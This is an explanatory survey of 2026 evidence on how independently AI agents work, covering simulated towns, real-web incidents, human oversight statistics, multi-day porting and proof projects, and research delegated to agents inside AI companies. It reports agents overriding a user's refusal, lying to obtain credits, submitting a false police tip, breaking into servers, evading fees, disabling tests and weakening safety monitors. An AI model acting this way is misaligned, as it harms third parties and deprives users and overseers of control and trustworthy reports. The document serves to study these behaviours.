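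A simulated user may well be more patient than a real one. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), ten people played a game with an AI helper called PEARL, and four of them complained that it interrupted. One said it "was telling me the answer before I asked it". Another got feedback after every change, even partway through a series of them. The players rarely objected to the advice itself, and several of those who complained liked the same kind of explanation when they had asked for it. Ten players are too few for a reliable percentage, but their complaints suggest that an agent can annoy users even when all its advice is correct.

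### Asking first

An agent that is unsure whether to act can ask the user, as coding agents do in ordinary use, but asking only helps if the agent respects the answer. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on smartphones, describes one that asked its user for confirmation and got a clear no. It then decided that a message was spam and blocked the sender anyway. Another agent assumed without asking that its user wanted to go shopping, opened a shopping app and started looking around in the account. A third failed to act when it was time for a grandmother's morning weather routine.

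The agent that blocked the sender is the most worrying of the three because its user had already been asked and had refused. The shopping agent misjudged what its user wanted, and asking could have prevented that.

### Fifteen days without an assignment

All these tests put the agent in a situation where it must decide whether to help. To see whether agents choose their own goals, researchers have to leave them alone for longer. People rarely do this, and even when AI companies delegate research to agents, only a small share of that work is high-level planning.

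*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put groups of ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The town had more than 40 locations, including a library, a police station and a town hall where agents could propose and vote on rules. The agents had over 120 tools, kept diaries and could read real news. Each had a role, such as scientist or mediator, but was free to do other things. The rules forbade theft, violence and arson, and agents that ran out of energy died.

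The researchers ran the town with four different models and once with a mixture.

| Model running the agents | Survivors | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | No crimes; 58 proposals and 32 new articles for the constitution |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Long philosophical exchanges; violence and arson to the end |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | Violence and arson; all dead within four days |
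| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | Little crime, but no votes and hardly any cooperation |
| All four | 3 of 10 | The most votes and posts, and early violence that levelled off |

The best example of an agent choosing a goal comes from the mixed town. On day 12, its "community anchor", an agent called Lovely that ran on Claude, published a statistical analysis of 2,110 logged actions. Lovely compared how aggressive agents were with how much science they produced, and made four predictions with probabilities so that it could check them later. The post cited four earlier papers from the town, including one by the other Claude agent. Lovely also built a monument to the agents that had died.

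Nobody had asked for this work, and statistics weren't part of Lovely's role. Akkil and colleagues call it a self-organised research programme, which is too grand a term for a few posts by two agents, and they don't rely on the post's numbers. But the agent did more than react to a trigger, since it picked a question, worked on it and planned to come back to it.

Agents often failed to achieve the goals they announced. The mixed town's survivors approved a new member called Lux, wrote it a welcome letter and drew up a welcome protocol, but Lux never appeared. Agents could also write new tools and vote to add them to their town, but across all five towns they added only two and used them nine times in total. The Claude agents passed a lot of legislation, including on a tax on inaction, but invented little that would let them do anything new.

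Agents also took initiative in less welcome ways. The Claude town had no crimes, but it had the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, an agent begged others for credits, claiming it had none left, when the town's records showed it still had some.

The setting prompted much of this behavior. An agent with a blog, bricks and no assignment will probably write posts and build things. But the GPT-5-mini agents had the same roles and tools and did hardly anything with them, so the choice of model clearly matters too. The other agents in a town may also matter. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions among themselves and in only 0.4% in the mixed town. These numbers come from one run of each town, although Akkil and colleagues say repeated runs had broadly the same outcomes. They used cheaper models instead of each company's best to save money, so larger or newer models might behave quite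 differently.

### Unwanted actions on real websites

On 9 October, Anthropic published an account of unintended actions its models had taken on the real internet. The best-known case happened on 18 July. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips to the police. The model wrote that it might have seen someone who matched the description and submitted the form.

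The page contained no description of a suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's account at length, adds that the model had instructions not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out filling in forms. The model left the name and contact fields empty. The tip went to spam, and Anthropic noticed it only on 28 September. The police called the delay unacceptable.

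Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the unintended actions into four groups: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on what the agent could fetch. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, so it broke into the university's server. In another, Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the fee while helping a researcher with a statistics project. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local governments. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

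The company has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is satisfied that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It moved some tests offline, dropped others and built a tool that blocked all the described cases when the company reran them. It is also moving its internal agents to centrally managed computers with tighter containment. Anthropic conceded that training models to behave well is not enough on its own, at least for now.

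The cases prove that such things happen but give little indication of how often. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* reports a count for an earlier and more serious set of incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could conceivably have reached the internet and found three incidents, or one in 47,000 runs. These incidents required an accidental fault in the set-up. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* explains that Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but the set-up connected it to the real internet. If most of the 141,006 runs had no such fault, the low rate mainly reflects how rare the fault was.

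*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives a better estimate for everyday work. Zhang and her colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation, used a language model to search 8,600 real coding sessions for cases where the agent weakened checks on its work without permission. Some agents merged code into the main version of a program without authorisation, and others switched off tests after reasoning that they shouldn't. Severe cases occurred in 1.9% of the 4,990 sessions from a public collection and in none of the 3,671 usable sessions from Transluce's own staff. The two groups differed in users, projects and probably models, so it's unclear which of these differences explains the gap.

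Test results may also make agents look worse than they are in use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models at OpenAI responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six handled them better in real use than in comparable tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but it did much better when told the test's correct purpose and much worse when told a wrong one. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may bypass a restriction that it would respect in a customer's system. Many of Anthropic's cases happened in tests, so they may not be typical of ordinary use, though the statistics project was real work.

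### Initiative or literal-mindedness

Anthropic attributes most of its October cases to "persistence". When Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. This can look like initiative, since nobody asked Mythos Preview to break into a server, but it can also look like a lack of initiative, since the model may be pursuing its assigned task without considering anything else.

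In the example of the family's agent, this counts as adding steps, because the user's goal stays the same and the agent chooses how to reach it. One way to check is to imagine the task without the obstacle. If the university's tool had been working, Mythos Preview would presumably have used it and not touched the server. If the state's data had been free, Mythos 5 would have had no reason to go around the fee. An agent with its own goal would have acted the same way even without the obstacle. Anthropic uses a separate term, agentic misalignment, for a model that pursues its own motivation against the user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human colleague.

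The earlier and more serious incidents fit the same pattern. Anthropic says that the models only tried to solve their exercises, which were simulated cyberattacks, and that some tried to stop. They also didn't hide what they had done. In July 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing gained access to production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in order to cheat on its test, according to Zhang.

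This behavior can be harmful even if it is only over-literal pursuit of a task. People usually want an agent to be persistent. A good agent tries another website when one is down, but it stops and asks when a website charges a fee. An automatic check of the result doesn't show which kind of obstacle the agent got past, so training that rewards finished tasks could easily strengthen both useful persistence and the habit of pushing on when the agent should ask.

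Misunderstanding doesn't explain every case. Anthropic edited the record of one of the cyberattack runs to make it clearer that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm had become more likely but attacked anyway. It gave its assignment more weight than the people it might hurt, though here too it wasn't pursuing a goal of its own.

The police tip differs from the other cases because there was no obstacle. Haiku chose what to do on that page only because its instructions told it to make up a task. Anthropic thinks Haiku was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, though it says this view may change. The list of forbidden actions didn't include police tips, and no list will include everything. But a person with the same instructions would have known without being told not to put example content in a murder inquiry.

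Akkil and colleagues argue that important limits should be built into the software around the model. In their town, an agent can't vote unless it is at the town hall, whatever text the model produces. Anthropic's decision to cut off live internet access works the same way. It prevents an agent from submitting a form on a real website even if nobody thought to forbid it, but it also prevents the agent from doing anything useful there.

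## How long deployed agents work without a person

In everyday use, an agent usually works for less than a minute before it stops and a person can step in. In extreme cases, groups of agents worked day and night for one to three weeks in 2026 to rewrite a large program or check a famous proof. People cite both kinds of figure as evidence of how independent agents have become.

### Most turns last under a minute

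Anthropic's February study drew on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's public API, which other businesses use to build Claude into their products. In Claude Code, the median turn, measured from when the agent starts until it next stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as steady.

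The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Someone who gives Claude Code 40 instructions a day could expect a turn of over 45 minutes about once every 25 days.

The figure fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returned from the holidays and moved from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. The newsletter Latent Space interprets the end of the same curve as a recovery that came with Claude Opus 4.6. Turn length depends heavily on who is using the agent and for what, so a change of a few minutes is weak evidence about the agent itself.

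### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

The two trends are consistent. Someone who approves each step can reject a bad one before it happens and has little reason to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to watch it and stop it when it goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. One weakness of the comparison is that it covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust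 an agent from the start.

Claude Code also limits its own independence by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks it asks more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by their cause. The most common reasons were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
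|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
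| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Anthropic warns that some of Claude's questions may be unnecessary and that it may not stop at the right moments.

Agents that other companies had built on Claude showed a similar pattern. A person seemed to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler, and in 73% overall. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible. Claude made these judgements too, and it sometimes recorded a person as involved when no one was, so the real level of involvement is probably lower.

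### Whether people hold agents back

Anthropic concludes that current models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang". This is plausible, but much of the evidence has other explanations.

The longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which is part of the case that ability alone doesn't explain the growth. But people need time to find out what a new model can do, and that would smooth out a jump. Ability alone could also explain the speed of the growth, since time horizons were doubling every three to four months, about as fast as the longest turns.

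Anthropic also cites its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The agent got better results with less help, which is a gain in independence, but this doesn't show that it had unused ability. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November, and a better model needs less correcting, so the numbers could have been the same even if staff had stepped in exactly as often as necessary throughout.

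The study compares the 99.9th percentile of turn length, about 42 minutes at the time, with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5, but warns that the two are not directly comparable. The five hours are how long the tasks take a person. If Opus 4.5 worked six times as fast as a person, a five-hour task would take it 50 minutes, not much more than 42. Most turns are far shorter, but most requests probably also involve far less than five hours of work.

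The reasons for stopping are more direct evidence of a gap. In nearly a quarter of its stops, Claude Code was asking for access or approval, so it lacked permission but not necessarily ability. In about a third of interruptions, though, people supplied knowledge or corrections, and without them the agent might well have gone wrong. To measure the gap properly, a company could take sessions where the work is easy to undo, switch off approvals in a random half of them, and compare the results.

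Caution can also be sensible when an agent is nearly always right. If checking a step takes two minutes and a missed mistake wastes three hours, checking saves time as long as it catches a mistake in more than one step in 90. A user who checks for this reason gives the agent less freedom than it could usually handle.

### People plan and agents carry out

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took around ten actions per instruction on average, occasionally more than 100.

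Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. Claude took about 16 actions per instruction when it also made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions.

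People who knew their subject got more work out of each instruction. In sessions by apparent novices, an instruction led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in sessions by apparent experts. Part of the difference comes from the tasks that experts choose. Among sessions with the same kind and value of task, occupation, month and model family, each step up the five-point scale of expertise went with 9% more actions, or about 41% more from bottom to top, compared with 140% before accounting for those factors.

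People with more expertise also had better results. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. To rate expertise, the raters looked at how precisely people gave directions and what they asked Claude to verify. Some supervision therefore seems to happen before the agent starts, when a person writes a request that leaves less to correct later.

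People also appear to have given the agent bigger jobs. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27% between October and April. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the shares spent running software, analysing data and writing documents grew. Bigger tasks may therefore partly explain why the longest turns became longer.

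Anthropic left out non-interactive runs, which it describes as a substantial share of activity. These runs have the least human involvement, so the figures probably understate how independently Claude Code works overall.

### Lawyers and recruiters with coding agents

At OpenAI, agents have spread well beyond programmers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that legal, finance and recruiting staff made Codex their main AI tool around April 2026. By June, the average lawyer or recruiter there generated more than 85% of their output tokens with it. Agents tend to produce much more text than chatbots for the same job, so Codex's share of the jobs may be much lower.

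Use also became heavier. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median active user's output grew 13-fold in the legal department and 32-fold in customer support. More than a quarter of what business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding, so some were delegating work outside their own jobs.

OpenAI also estimated how long a person would have needed to do what its individual customers requested. In May 2026, 70.2% of the sampled users made at least one request estimated at more than an hour, and 25.6% made at least one estimated at more than eight hours. A language model made these estimates, which OpenAI calls directional. They don't show whether Codex completed the requests, and a user with one large request among many small ones is still counted.

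The top 1% of daily users inside OpenAI regularly had agents do more than 60 hours of work in a day. That takes two or three agents running around the clock, or six running for ten hours, so some of this work probably ran with nobody watching.

### Projects that ran for days

Five projects from 2026 give an idea of the upper end.

| Project | Duration | Agents | What people did | Reported cost | Main check |
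|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port of Bun to Rust | 11 days | About 64 at peak | One engineer designed the process, watched it and corrected it | About $165,000 | Existing test suite |
| Port of GitHub's Copilot agent software to Rust | About 14.5 weeks | — | Reviewed the code | About $120,000 | Automated tests and human review |
| Formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | Dozens | Gave occasional high-level instructions | 6 billion output tokens | Proof checker |
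| Formal classification of finite simple groups | 24 days | Dozens | Supplied a plan and directed the agents | — | Proof checker |
| Attack on HAWK | 60 hours | Several | One researcher gave advice on organising the work | About $100,000 | Running the attack |

**Bun.** Bun is a toolkit for running JavaScript programs. It had 535,496 lines of code in Zig, a language that leaves the management of memory to the programmer, and mistakes in this kept causing crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the port. As Sumner explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), it went roughly like this:

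1. Sumner talked to Claude for about three hours about how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide.
2. Agents tried the guide on 3 of the 1,448 files.
3. They then translated the rest. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning.
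4. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, which 64 agents divided among themselves.
5. Agents worked through the failing tests until the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the output and had Claude change the process when something went wrong. About two minutes into the main translation, agents that shared a folder began to interfere with one another's unsaved changes, so he banned the commands responsible. Later the agents got the code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Sumner did much of the work behind what Willison calls "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

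Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. If so, 11 days of one person's attention replaced roughly 700 working days, not counting the security reviews and repairs that followed.

GitHub moved its Copilot runtime to Rust piece by piece, keeping old and new code working together while it continued to release new versions. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports more than 800,000 lines in 128 pull requests (batches of proposed changes), an average of more than 6,000 lines each. Few people can read that much code closely, so the reviewers must have relied heavily on automated tests.

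Headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 in tokens with porting the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, according to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026). That sum excludes the time people spent reviewing the code. But the port might not have happened without agents. Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable" before them.

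In August 2026, Claude agents translated a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the translation is 13 million lines long. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, occasionally told the agents which part of the proof to do next, and they received no other human guidance on mathematics.

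The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng had built with others, including colleagues at DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory. Prove2Me keeps a map of all the statements and how they depend on each other. The agents used this map to choose what to prove next, so they didn't have to keep the whole project's history in their context windows.

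Anthropic does not say what the proof cost. The agents produced nearly nine times as many output tokens as those in the Bun port, so at the same cost per output token the proof would have cost about $1.4 million. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, says that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Mathematicians already knew that the theorem was true. Buzzard considers the result much more important for the future of checking proofs.

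**Finite simple groups.** Groups describe symmetry, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The proof that the list of finite simple groups is complete fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed agents that turned the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean. People were more involved than in the Fermat project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, includes the initial plan they gave the agents and lists 31 human contributors.

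The agents could not simply copy the published proof because it contained mistakes. Axiom counts 34 noteworthy places where the new version had to depart from the literature. The new version uses a different argument for one of the theorems.

Earlier in the year, a team led from Tsinghua University formalised four theorems as steps toward the same classification. The longest run by the team's AI system lasted 9.17 days and went through hundreds of compactions, according to ScienceNet's *AI写下近百万行代码* (2026). The system paused to refer doubtful points to a person. This is a better example of one long run than the Bun port, where each agent did a small piece of work and handed it on.

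HAWK is a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how agents running on Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had exploited. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

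The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly advised the agents on how to keep track of ideas and which software to use. One agent rejected the decisive idea too early, but a second found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

### What the agents had to work from

All five projects had an automatic check, and all except the attack on HAWK also had a finished proof or program to follow, which largely determined what to do. People make about 70% of the planning decisions in ordinary sessions, but in those four projects, Wiles, the group theorists and the programmers of the old software had made many of these decisions years before.

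Automated checks replaced much of the human supervision during the run. A compiler or proof checker can reject a faulty step before hundreds of others depend on it. It also gives each agent a small task with a clear end, such as fixing one error or proving one statement. Bun's tests contain more than a million individual checks, which the agents could run as often as necessary but no person could have gone through after every change.

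These projects are therefore good evidence that agents can work for days on verifiable tasks. They give little reason to think that agents could spend 11 days designing a brochure or planning a wedding and produce equally reliable work. The companies also chose to publish successes, mostly achieved with their own products, so the projects do not show how often such attempts fail.

Even a thorough check covers only some of what people care about. The port of Bun passed every test but still introduced 19 known faults, all since repaired. One came from a command inside a debugging check. Rust leaves such checks out of the released program, so the command ran during development but not for users. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that it proves the intended theorem, so Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the agents' version of Fermat's theorem matched the one in Lean's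 main library.

Another of Anthropic's results from July had no such easy check. Mythos Preview was looking for a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. At first, its answer was that no improvement was possible. After it started on the version it eventually attacked, the researcher sent only three substantive messages in three days, mostly asking for a more ambitious result. After about a week, it had found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best one known.

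This attack still requires encrypting 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so nobody can run it to test it. Two researchers who were not experts in cryptography needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The agents had less guidance than those that attacked HAWK, but the work probably took far more human time.

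## Research work delegated to agents inside AI companies

The companies that build AI models give much of their own research work to agents, and they are well placed to see how well the agents do it. Their staff can use new models before customers do, and they have records of what the agents did. The agents also do real work, in which instructions are incomplete, plans change and some experiments lead nowhere.

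AI companies also have an interest in the results. A company that sells agents benefits from showing that they speed up research. But if its safety policy calls for extra concern once AI speeds up the company's research beyond a certain threshold, it may prefer a result just below that threshold.

### Agent hours and human hours

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly. By June, the median researcher was generating more than 50 times as many output tokens a month as in November 2025, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

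By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of tokens a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. In October, the figures were $2,400 and $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which summarises a second OpenAI report, from November. Part of the increase may come from more expensive models, so researchers didn't necessarily give agents four times as much work.

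Until June, OpenAI's agents together ran for fewer hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for about 25 hours (3.1 eight-hour workdays) for every workday of human labour. One agent running day and night would nearly reach that total, as would three agents running through office hours.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. But the figure measures how long the agents ran, so an agent that spends six hours on a hopeless approach adds six hours to the total, and one that finds a faster way to do the same job adds less.

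In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But the company's computing power grew a lot over the same period, which lets researchers run more experiments even without help from agents.

### What researchers hand over

OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a list of research activities from Epoch AI. The list covers six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and run monitoring. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the output.

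As agents gave more technical help, OpenAI researchers also asked their colleagues for less. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal help channels, and OpenAI knows of no other staffed channel that they moved to. These declines are useful evidence because they don't depend on anyone's rating of an agent's work. But they show that agents are good at answering researchers' questions, not that agents can do research alone.

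OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. If a team's output depended only on the number of people, six people with agents would produce at least as much as ten without, or about 1.7 times as much per person. The trade was hypothetical, however. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the small sample and the wording, among other things, and its own earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

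People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide when to pause. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In October, OpenAI reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. How much work a company can delegate therefore also depends on how well it can contain the agents.

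### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI estimates success rates by having an AI classifier, itself an agent, examine researchers' sessions. The company groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need to do them. It counts only tasks whose outcome it can determine, and leaves out those where the classifier is uncertain.

Excluding unclear cases can change the success rate considerably. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 40 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear. The reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The unclear cases are probably not a random sample, because it's harder to check whether an agent drew the right conclusion from an experiment than whether a program runs. If agents are also worse at drawing conclusions from experiments, the published rate is too high for research as a whole. Counting the unclear cases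 could also make the rate too high, because AI reviewers can be far too generous, as they were with the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

The September report found that success rates had generally risen between January and July, but that agents still needed a lot of steering. Over the previous six months, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

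The November report gives success rates without any intervention:

| Estimated human task time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents completed about one in eight of the longer tasks on their own in March, and more than one in three in October. OpenAI used an updated method for these figures, so they can't simply be added to the September series. It also cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents.

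Such a change could matter a lot, because success depends heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models and serving them to users. If these were the only two kinds of task and monitoring grew from a quarter of them to half, the overall success rate would rise from 38.5% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. Monitoring did grow noticeably at OpenAI between January and August. But researchers may also have started to assign harder tasks as the agents improved, in which case the table understates the progress.

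### The research intern

OpenAI claimed in September to have built its automated research intern, but as Gear Live (2026) points out, the company chose and defined the target and did the measuring and grading itself. The definition covers any system that "can carry out" well-defined tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By that definition, the claim is credible but modest. "Can carry out" sets no success rate, and "under human direction" allows any number of interventions. A task of a few days is longer than either band in the November figures, but METR's time-horizon formula can be used to extrapolate from them. Fitting a curve to the October rates, with the two bands placed at 3 and 6 hours, gives an unassisted success rate of about 18% on a task of three eight-hour days. The curve rests on only two points, so the true rate could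 be quite different. But the estimate illustrates how OpenAI could meet its target with a system that fails most tasks of this length without help.

### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code itself instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began working alone for longer. Claude writes much of the code while the engineer directs and reviews. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

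Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used several standard economic models to estimate how much coding agents alone increase a researcher's effective output. He assumed that each line of code was as useful as before, and all of the models gave an increase of more than twofold. He presents this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

Estimates of how much extra code raises research output depend heavily on the assumptions. In one simple textbook model, output grows with the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If coding is a third of research, eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3), or twice the output. If it is a fifth, the same increase gives about 1.5 times the output. If Claude uses twice as many lines as a person for the same job, the eightfold increase in code is really fourfold, and a share of one third gives about 1.6 times the output.

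Anthropic's public risk report in August described the gain as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so "about two" would have been more informative than "less than twofold".

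The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

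### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic unusually closely for its review. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

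METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old rate, the past year's progress would have taken nearly two years.

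Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure falls to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier figures are too low or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

The result also depends on internal models that the public has never used. With recent internal models included, the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9. The public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of later AI). He thinks the internal models rule this out.

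METR's best guess, which it considers very uncertain, is that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The benchmark estimate is that Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast as before. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

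Outsiders can check only part of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the matter.

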